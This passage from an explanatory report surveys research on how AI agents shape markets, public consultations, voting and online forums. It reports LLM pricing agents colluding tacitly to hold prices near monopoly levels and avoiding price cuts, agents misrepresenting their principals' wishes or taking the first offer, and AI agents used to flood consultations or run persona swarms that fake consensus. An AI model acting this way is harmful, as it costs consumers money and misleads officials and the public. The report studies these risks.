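| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | +46% | 208 | $0.018 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | +23% | 542 | $0.013 |
| 5 | $1.51 (lowest seller) | $1.31 | at least +15% | never | $0.057 |

Three sellers competed no harder than two, charging $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three. Collusion weakened only when a fourth and fifth seller joined, and even five sellers charged well above the competitive price. Prices took longer to settle with more sellers, but repeated runs ended within a few cents of one another however many sellers there were, which gives little support to the idea that more sellers make prices less predictable.

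Which models the sellers use can matter much more. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with 20 runs for each combination, and measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopolist the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent on average and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 per cent. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none of it, but consumers did not benefit, because the sellers' prices drifted to $2.62 on average, so high that customers stopped buying.

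Some of these markets ended very differently from one run to the next. Half the DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled between $1.60 and $2.20. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at $3.00, every Gemini agent's opening price, much as a population can get stuck with an arbitrary convention. The number of sellers cannot explain the spread, because Keppo and colleagues also used four copies of a DeepSeek model and their runs agreed almost to the cent. Lee switched the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, which may explain part of the spread.

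Mixed markets were hard to forecast from markets with a single model. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 per cent of the extra profit, whereas the average of the single-model results was 76 per cent. Claude and DeepSeek sellers captured 33 per cent, against an average of 52. However, Lee made seven such comparisons, and none of the gaps is statistically significant after correcting for that number. The spread across runs also depended on the mix. Markets with Gemini and Claude sellers ended near the monopoly profit in 19 of 20 runs, an entropy of 0.29 bits. With one seller from each company, three runs ended near the monopoly profit, seven partway and ten near the competitive level, an entropy of 1.44 bits.

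Across the mixtures, DeepSeek consistently earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high, but the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. Someone could therefore predict which seller would profit most, even if they couldn't predict the price.

Small changes to a market can also end collusion. In Garra's experiments, adding a seller that set prices at random pushed prices below the competitive level, while a warning in the prompt only reduced them. Keppo and colleagues found that a warning had a much larger effect on GPT-5-mini, whose prices fell almost to cost. There is less evidence from real markets, and it mostly concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Someone forecasting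 petrol prices would therefore have needed to know whether both stations used the software.

### Haggling on people's behalf

In all these markets, a formula represents the customers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office marketplace for real goods, agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude first interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend.

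Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one version, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants did not know which until the end. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard that went to someone who already owned the same model.

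Agents running Opus, the better model, got better prices than agents running Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices. But wording greatly affected the behavior of the pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues, so a forecaster can't assume from one market whether a detail will matter in another.

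The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other. In a blind ranking, 17 of them preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a gap that could be due to chance.

The exact amounts may not carry over to other people, because the volunteers were few and all worked for the company that makes the models. But an outside observer with the price records could forecast that owners of weaker agents would lose a few dollars per deal. The owners didn't notice these losses, so they had no reason to expect them or to switch to a better agent. The disadvantage could therefore last longer than economists would expect if customers could judge what they buy.

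### More options and worse choices

Microsoft researchers built a larger test, with invented customers and businesses. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, asked businesses about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one. The customer's benefit from a deal was

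U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it missed any, and V is twice the average price of the items. The researchers added up U over all customers.

When the directory showed each agent the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They did worse with an ordinary text search, though still better than a shopper who picked the cheapest menu without knowing about the amenities.

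Then the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. In the restaurant market, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all but did not choose better. The numbers of customers and businesses stayed the same throughout, so the losses came from each agent having more options to consider rather than from more agents taking part.

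The agents' habit of taking the first offer probably explains some of the decline. In a separate test with three identical businesses, agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. An agent that writes to many poorly matched businesses is likely to hear from one of them first. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices.

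Because of this bias, a forecaster can predict the winners better from how quickly each business replies than from menus and prices alone. If one restaurant's agent always answers first, that restaurant will almost certainly get the order. If all the restaurants answer within the same fraction of a second, a network delay could decide who gets the order, which makes the winner close to random. Businesses would also have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their food.

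Sellers could learn to exploit such habits without agreeing to do so. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit shopping agents' biases. The agents in the Microsoft market could not learn from one round to the next, so the study of that market doesn't show whether such collusion would develop there. The models in that study also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

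### The case for more predictable markets

Some economists expect agents to make markets work more like the ones in textbooks. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from an idea that the economist Ronald Coase put forward in 1937. People who use a market face transaction costs on top of the price of the goods, because they have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps its word. These costs explain much of how firms and markets are organized, and an agent can do most of the work involved for very little money.

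In the simplest textbook market, sellers offer the same product and every buyer knows every price, so any seller who charges much above cost loses all its customers. A forecaster needs to know little more than the cost to predict the price. In real markets, firms earn extra from customers who don't compare, such as people who choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone. Predicting those prices requires knowing how many people will make which mistakes. If agents stopped making these mistakes, forecasters could ignore them, and prices would be much easier to predict. Agents might also be less susceptible to advertising that contains no information, and they could negotiate with many sellers at once for months.

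Price differences for the same product largely persisted after the internet made searching much easier, though many economists had similarly expected them to disappear. Shahidi and colleagues suggest this was partly because people's time became more valuable as searching became quicker, a reason that would not apply to agents. Another reason might apply even more strongly to agents. When products differ, easier search helps people find the one that suits them best, and they are then less willing to switch to a cheaper one. Agents that know their principals' tastes well could therefore lead to higher and more varied prices.

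Several other conditions would have to hold. An agent has to know what its principal wants, which is easier when the principal is selling a house, and cares mainly about price and speed, than when the principal is buying one. It has to compare offers, but the agents in the Microsoft market often took the first one. Platforms have to admit outside agents rather than require customers to use the platform's own, which may steer them towards the platform's preferred products. Sellers could respond by making prices harder to compare, or by charging each customer a different price, in which case there would be no single market price to forecast. Sellers also have to compete, whereas the pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues avoided cutting prices because that could start a price war.

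Congestion can make outcomes worse even if every agent does its job well. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When a tailored cover letter takes no effort to write, it makes sense for each applicant to send more of them, but employers then have more to read and find it harder to pick the right person. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work with 100 employers, and each employer can read 100 applications properly. If everyone applies to ten employers, each employer receives about 100 applications and reads them all. If everyone's agent applies to every employer, each employer receives 1,000 and reads a tenth of them. Who gets hired then depends heavily on which applications are read.

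In this example, the same number of applicants each send more applications. A small fee per application could restore the old balance, and Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to introduce such charges and limits. Without them, cheap agents could make markets in standard goods, such as batteries, behave more as textbooks predict, while making it harder to foresee who gets a job, a flat or anything else that someone allocates by choosing among many requests.

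## Votes, consultations and negotiations conducted through agents

In formal politics, agents can file comments, petitions and complaints for citizens and groups, advise on votes or cast them, and negotiate or lobby. Government offices already face the kind of congestion that Shahidi and colleagues describe among job applicants, and officials now report receiving many AI-written filings. Evidence on voting comes mostly from simulations, and there is hardly any on negotiation.

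### The net-neutrality comments of 2017

Before a US agency makes or repeals a rule, it normally has to publish its proposal, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster delivery. It received over 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

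A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of the fake net neutrality comments, and a 19-year-old college student who opposed the industry's position produced another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* Nobody knows who sent the rest. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) reports that the investigation also found half a million fake letters to Congress. The industry had hired marketing companies to gather support, and three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million for fabricating it. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

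One campaign and one student accounted for almost three-quarters of all the comments, and neither used language models. The commission repealed the rules, as its majority had said it would. A forecast based on the commissioners' known views would have been right, and counting the comments would not have improved it.

### What agencies and legislatures report now

A study published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026 described a similar flood of responses in Britain. The health department had received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping, and flagged 90,835 of them as the work of bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of these answered exactly three questions, and over 99.9 per cent opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Black's *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that 79.6 per cent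 of the remaining responses supported the plans. If everyone answered the question about the plans, counting the bots would have cut support to about 19 per cent.

The department left the flagged responses out of its analysis (Bowthorpe, 2026, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*), and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. Newspapers called the senders AI bots, but a simple script without AI can tick three boxes on 90,000 responses. The study could not check the department's classification or identify the sender.

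In 2025 Southern California's air-quality agency considered phasing out gas appliances and received more than 20,000 comments against the idea. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) traces the comments to an AI-powered platform and says they may have swayed the board, which dropped the plan. According to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), the agency's executive director received an email thanking him for his "opposition". The agency contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. A spokesperson told Planning Magazine that five replied, and three of them said they had not written. The agency never determined whether AI had written the emails, and nobody knows how the board would have voted without them.

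Comments that differ in wording are harder to sort than identical ones. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a 2023 tax proposal on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments, some from people who said they had used AI. The Internal Revenue Service has software that groups near-identical comments, but AI words the same point differently for each person. Officials cannot tell which comments AI wrote, and they must consider every distinct comment whether or not AI wrote it. The comments still did not substantially delay the rule, which Congress overturned in 2025. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that opponents of a rule could use varied comments to slow an agency down.

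Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*) searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. They found 84, including in consultations on Japan's energy plan and on local planning in the UK. In 87 per cent of the cases, the AI wrote text and a person seems to have done the rest. They don't claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT. Petitions to the German parliament have also jumped, and complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to the Ukrainian news report *AI agents are flooding government services with requests* (Syzov, 2026).

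Few of these cases involve agents that act with little human approval, although such agents are coming. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, Beckett (2026) describes building one to request documents from the European Commission after finding the official procedure slow and exhausting.

Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives (2026) would give every agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Stephen Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has an AI tool that classifies commenters by whether they support a rule. Mistakes in reading comments, as well as in writing them,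 then affect the official tally.

### Why cheap comments tell officials less

Many public procedures are hard to use, which helps governments ration demand, as Freedman (2026) points out in *Drowning in slop*. The effort was also evidence that people cared. If a letter took an hour to write, the sender cared enough to spend that hour, and one person could not write thousands.

Suppose a council thinks it equally likely that most residents support a plan and that most oppose it. When each letter takes an hour to write, 10,000 letters of protest arrive half the time if most residents oppose the plan, and 1 per cent of the time if most support it. A council that receives them can be 98 per cent sure that most residents are opposed. Now suppose a lone campaigner also has an agent that sends 10,000 letters half the time, whatever the residents think. That many letters then arrive 75 per cent of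 the time if most residents oppose the plan and about 50 per cent of the time if most support it, so the council can be only 60 per cent sure that most are opposed.

The number of comments is no longer a good guide to opinion here because comments no longer correspond to people. If every resident had an agent and each agent could file only one comment, the count would be a better guide than it ever was, though it would no longer show who cared enough to spend an hour commenting. Enforcing that limit requires some identity check. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services, and warn that quicker remedies such as fees keep out poorer people.

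Notice-and-comment rulemaking isn't a vote, so comments can still be useful when their number isn't. A single letter that points out a flaw in a rule can matter more than a million that only oppose it. *Fraudulent malattributed comments in agency rulemaking* argues on similar grounds that the alarm over fake comments comes from misunderstanding the purpose of the process. This argument works for agencies that have to justify their rules with reasons, but less well for an elected board, which may reasonably want to know how many voters a decision will anger.

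### Condorcet's theorem and correlated delegates

Votes differ from comments because each voter has a fixed number of them. The classic argument for trusting large electorates comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, N, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

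P(N) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. If p is above one half, P(N) rises towards certainty as voters join. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero.

Suppose AI delegates now cast the votes. Each delegate adopts a view shared by all of them 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because they have the same underlying model, and judges independently the rest of the time. The shared view and the independent judgments are each right 60 per cent of the time.

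| Number of delegates | Majority is right, independent delegates | Majority is right, partly shared view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 62% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 60% |

When the shared view is right, each delegate is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. When it is wrong, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so a small group can still reach the right answer by luck, but a large one almost never does. Past about 20 delegates, adding more therefore makes the majority less reliable, and a majority vote of a thousand delegates is no more reliable than a single delegate.

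The correlation between any two delegates in this example is only 0.09, while studies have found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 between language models' errors. If delegates adopted the shared view less than a sixth of the time, their independent judgements would outweigh it in a large enough group, and adding delegates would help again.

The vote also becomes harder to forecast for anyone who can't test the model beforehand. With 1,001 delegates, the partly shared view raises the entropy of the result from almost zero to 0.97 bits.

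Many political votes have no correct answer because they settle what people want. A delegate should therefore report its principal's preference, and the direction of its mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose 55 per cent of voters favour a new tram line. If delegates misreport 15 per cent of votes on each side, measured support is 53.5 per cent and the tram still wins. If they misreport 15 per cent of supporters' votes but none of the opponents', measured support is about 47 per cent and the tram loses, even though only about 8 per cent of all votes are wrong, compared with 15 per cent in the first case. A larger electorate makes this wrong result more consistent.

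### Experiments with AI voters

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, compared 180 students in Zurich with 180 language-model voters. Both groups voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs, choosing from 24 city projects. When the GPT-4 Turbo voters received descriptions of the students' stated interests, their overall ranking ordered about 77 per cent of project pairs the same way as the students' ranking. Without the descriptions, the figure was about 70 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent.

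The model's votes varied less than the students'. When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, students chose anywhere from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 voters clustered around five. Raising the randomness of the model's answers made its votes more varied but less like the students'. The descriptions also influenced the model's votes too strongly, and GPT-4 voters favoured their own district and preferred type of project more than the students did.

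The voting method affected the models more than the students. Across four methods, such as ranking projects or distributing points, the students' totals put about 90 per cent of project pairs in the same order, compared with about 85 per cent for GPT-4 and about 72 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2. Reversing the list of projects completely reshuffled LLaMA-2's overall ranking. Each simulated voter gave convincing reasons for its choices with either order, so reading the explanations one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Yang and colleagues had no data on how much reversing the list would have affected the students.

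In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created over 50,000 AI voters to imitate people in 363 elections. In US presidential elections with two options, the AI choice matched the person's 84.5 per cent of the time. In the Swiss town of Aarau, where people voted to choose among many local projects, the average match was only 5.7 per cent, or 28 per cent in a survey version. An ordinary machine-learning model did slightly better than the language models.

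The totals matched much better than the individual votes, especially with proportional methods. The usual method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Under the method of equal shares, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, which can only fund projects they support. With equal shares and a similar method, AI voters' winners matched people's by about 70 per cent on average. Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need little support to win under equal shares, so they tend to win whoever votes. Some of the stability therefore comes from results that depend less on the votes, which has both benefits and drawbacks in a democracy. The advantage of proportional methods shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

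The models in both studies are old, and current ones may imitate voters better. But it would still be unclear what counts as voting faithfully. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), models voted on behalf of people described in written profiles, both as delegates who follow the person's wishes and as trustees who look after the person's long-term interests. The vote sometimes changed with the role, so a forecaster would need to know the agent's role as well as the voter and the model.

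### Organisations that vote by token

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online groups that manage shared money or software through votes, usually weighted by how many digital tokens each member holds. They suit voting agents because proposals and votes are public and members often don't take part. *DAO-AI* (2025) mentions proposals for personal voting agents in one DAO, Arbitrum.

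*DAO-AI* also reports a test in which AI votes on past proposals matched the final outcome about 93 per cent of the time. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which says the test covered 3,383 proposals in eight large DAOs, concludes that language models can already approximate the median voter. But the match rate needs to be compared with the share of proposals that passed, because if 90 per cent passed, an agent that always voted yes would be right 90 per cent of the time. Predicting past votes also does not show what would happen if agents held many of the votes themselves.

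Such voting agents are rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and found only ten that describe agents taking part in governance, including a voting delegate called Governatooorr. Other mentions of governance almost always referred to tokens that give people voting rights.

### Deliberation, negotiation and lobbying

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study a public website of the same name that they built. It is the nearest thing to political negotiation between people's agents. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and can then join debates on its own. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a joint statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The site combines the rankings to pick a winner. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

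Agents wrote more similar opinions when they acted alone than when they first interviewed the user on the topic. The average similarity score was 0.75 without an interview and 0.65 with one. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Longer notes about the user didn't make opinions more distinctive either. Agents recognised the winning statements as their own, but those statements were vague about what anyone should do. Low and colleagues found that statements with definite commitments were more useful to a policymaker but less representative.

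Habermolt's agents rank statements but do not bargain, and nothing binding depends on the result. There seems to be no documented case of agents negotiating a law, a coalition or a treaty for opposing principals. Predictions about such talks therefore rest on analogy with the commercial haggling in Anthropic's Project Deal, where both sides could see a price and walk away. Lobbying is slightly better documented, since the campaign in Southern California was a form of it. Persuasion by coordinated accounts is a separate matter because it targets public opinion rather than a formal procedure.

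### Schneier and Sanders, and the case for faithful delegates

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders describe many possible uses of AI in politics, and how each could go wrong, in their book *Rewiring Democracy*. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a newspaper-style column about the book, gives two examples. Agents could watch a whole industry for signs of rule-breaking and tell human inspectors where to look, but the industry could build agents that find loopholes. Agents could also help people without lawyers bring their own cases, but courts that don't adapt could be overwhelmed. There is some evidence for the second risk. Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blame AI-written claims.

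The column goes further than these examples, describing an imagined disaster in 2028 in which agents that each do their job bring down cloud services, power and markets. It argues that the variety of uses will make the world "dramatically unpredictable". This analogy with a stock-market flash crash fits formal politics poorly. In a secret ballot, one agent's vote can't set off another's the way one trader's sale can set off another sale. Consultations last for weeks, and officials then take months to read the replies. The analogy works better for token votes that members can watch as they come in, especially if agents wait to see which side is winning.

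Faithful agents could instead make public preferences easier to know. Many people never vote or answer a consultation, so officials guess at their wishes from the few who do. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) simulated groups that vote repeatedly, with delegates that learned the habits of absent members and voted for them. The results largely matched those of full turnout and improved as delegates saw more rounds, while the number of voters had little effect. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this result promising, but also reports experiments with a different kind of game in which most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

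Majumdar and colleagues found something similar with real votes from Aarau. AI stand-ins for likely abstainers restored some of the projects that would have won if everyone had voted, and they did this better than stand-ins for randomly chosen people. Both studies could check the stand-ins against known or simulated preferences, but a real election would not provide those preferences for absent voters.

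The principals would have to do the checking. On Habermolt, users can correct any opinion their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the one most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users with agents hosted on the site have ever changed an opinion. The others may be satisfied or may not have looked, and the site's records don't show which.

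## Online discussion in which agents post and reply

Online forum software counts votes and comments as they arrive, and the totals determine what the next visitor sees first. A few early posts can therefore change what thousands of later visitors read and answer. Unlike a public consultation, a forum has no closing date and no official who reads the replies.

Agents react faster than people. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 55 seconds between a post and its first comment on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents can also post far more than people. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every three to four minutes around the clock.

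An agent can keep the same identity for as long as its owner runs it. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), Moltbook owners write an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules in text files, and another file keeps its memory between sessions. Yet agents respond to signs of popularity much as people do. In the simulated social network in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), they were more likely to react to posts that already looked popular.

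### How a small lead becomes a dominant topic

Suppose two equally interesting posts, A and B, appear on a forum at the same time. The forum puts the post with more votes at the top, and each voting agent picks the top post 70 per cent of the time. When the posts are tied, each is equally likely to get the next vote.

1. The first agent happens to vote for A, which moves to the top.
2. Each later voter now picks A with a probability of 70 per cent. B still has a 43 per cent chance of drawing level at some point, and if it does, the race starts again.
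3. Once A is five votes ahead, the chance that B ever draws level is only 1.4 per cent.
4. A goes on collecting 70 per cent of the votes. After 10,000 votes it has about 7,000, and it looks like the topic everyone cares about.

When two equally good posts compete, the one that gets the first vote ends up winning 79 per cent of the time. The final split is easy to forecast because it is close to 70–30 in every long run, and more votes bring it closer. But before voting starts, each post is equally likely to win, so the uncertainty about the winner is one bit of entropy however many agents vote.

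Votes arrive faster when there are more agents. If 1,000 agents each vote once every half hour, at evenly spread times, the first ten votes take 18 seconds. With 100,000 agents, they take about a fifth of a second, so no moderator could step in before one post had a lead that was hard to reverse.

The agents that repeated the music-download experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* behaved somewhat like this. Each world with visible recommendation counts had 720 agents. When songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. When agents saw the counts but not a ranked list, the same was true for 12 of the models but not for people.

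People also corrected early accidents more reliably than agents did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones. With ranked lists, the agents' later choices showed almost no such improvement on average. Part of this gap may exist because the agents read lyrics while the people listened to music. More capable models were less prone to cascades. With ranked lists, the worlds of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from one another slightly less than the human worlds did.

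### Who was active on Moltbook

Moltbook is the largest test so far of how agents behave in a discussion that no experimenter controls. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's opening until 6 October. They found that 184,909 accounts had posted or commented, about 12 per cent of the 1.5 million or more registered. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90 per cent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each.

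It is harder to tell how many of the active accounts had people steering them. Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, so one left alone should post at regular intervals. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measures how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. The result is 0 if every gap is four hours, and above 1 if three gaps are one hour and a fourth is 13. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were influenced, and the rest fell in between.

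The second figure may be too high. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent can also post irregularly because another agent mentioned it, a connection failed or its owner's laptop was off.

Li's main check used a 44-hour outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts that posted irregularly made up 88 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 37 per cent overall, which is consistent with people steering them. But Li also attributes a surge of regular posting over the next few days to autonomous agents not needing to be reconnected, and the two explanations conflict. The exact share of accounts steered by people is therefore uncertain.

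Li traced six themes from Moltbook that had drawn worldwide attention, including claims of consciousness, a religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. None of them began with a clearly autonomous account. The share of posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43 per cent before the outage to 0.06 per cent afterwards. The early posts were therefore a poor basis for predicting what agents would go on to write if left alone.

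### Attention, and how it compares with human forums

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. Attention to accounts was less concentrated, with the top tenth of agents receiving nearly half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026).

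Some statistics of agents' discussions closely resemble those of human discussions. De Marzo and colleagues found that new comments arrive at a rate roughly inversely proportional to a post's age, as earlier research had found on Twitter. A ten-hour-old post gets about a tenth as many comments per hour as a one-hour-old post. The pattern was the same in posts from seven months. Other statistics differ considerably between agents and humans. The Moltbook figures below come from De Marzo and colleagues and Zerhoudi and colleagues, who take the human figures from earlier studies.

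| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' replies in their own threads | 9% of authors ever return | authors take part in 30–40% of their threads (Reddit) |
| Interactions that the other side returns | 3.3% | 22–60% |
| Downvotes as a share of all votes | 0.3% | 10–20% |
| Upvotes on a post with ten times as many comments | about 6 times as many | about 10 times as many (Reddit) |
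| Shape of large discussions | wide but shallow, whatever their size | deeper threads are more common |

The last row is only a loose comparison, because discussion depth and width are related in much the same way on Moltbook as on Reddit and Twitter.

Someone who knows these regularities can predict that most threads will be inactive within hours and that a few will become huge, but not which few. The regularities also can't show how much outcomes vary across runs, because Moltbook has run only once.

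### Influence or parallel posting

Thousands of agents in the same forum need not influence one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this on the first weeks of Moltbook. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular ones, and checked which its next ten posts resembled more. If agents learned from votes, their later posts would shift towards their popular ones. The posts shifted that way no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

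A second test compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than expected by chance. Highly active agents changed their subjects the least.

The whole population did change its behavior in response to a shared file. Agents fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server, every half hour by default, and work through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instructions with the agents' activity and linked three abrupt shifts to changes in the instructions. Daily posts halved after a redesign of the checklist in March. Agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. Much of the apparent change in the agents' social habits was therefore a common response to one text, and reading the new version would have been a better way to forecast the change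 than studying the agents' conversations.

De Marzo and colleagues instead attribute Moltbook's statistics to agents that follow majorities and flock to popular content. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can join the busiest thread because it is busy and still write about the same subjects as before in its own posts. Agents elsewhere have copied more than each other's choice of threads. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found that simple copying of whatever was visible explains most of the structure that thousands of agents created on a small public wiki in June 2026.

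### False personas and manufactured consensus

An agent that posts for its principal represents a real person. If a nurse's agent argues for shorter shifts, its post is evidence that at least one nurse wants them, even if the agent chose the words. A post from a false persona claiming to be a nurse doesn't provide that evidence, and one operator can run thousands of such personas. Schroeder and colleagues accept that personal AI tools could widen civic participation, for example among people who lack time or don't speak the language well, if users disclose the tools and don't impersonate anyone.

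Their paper, which *Science* published in January 2026, is about malicious swarms. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. Agents with different styles and schedules would look like independent people.

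The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is "synthetic consensus". Personas plant an idea in many separate communities, adapt it to each one and like the posts that repeat it. People who judge what is normal by what others seem to think then move towards the view of a majority that doesn't exist. The problem resembles correlated errors among models, because a reader may count fifty agreeing accounts as fifty independent opinions when they amount to one.

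The paper is a policy article with no new experiment, but some of what it describes has happened. In laboratory studies, language models have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will learn from the copies.

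But the paper gives no example of a complete swarm in operation, and Schroeder and colleagues call their account of how swarms could harm democracy "conditional claims". They are projecting when they write about swarms that run millions of small tests to improve their messages, or that slowly destroy trust in election authorities.

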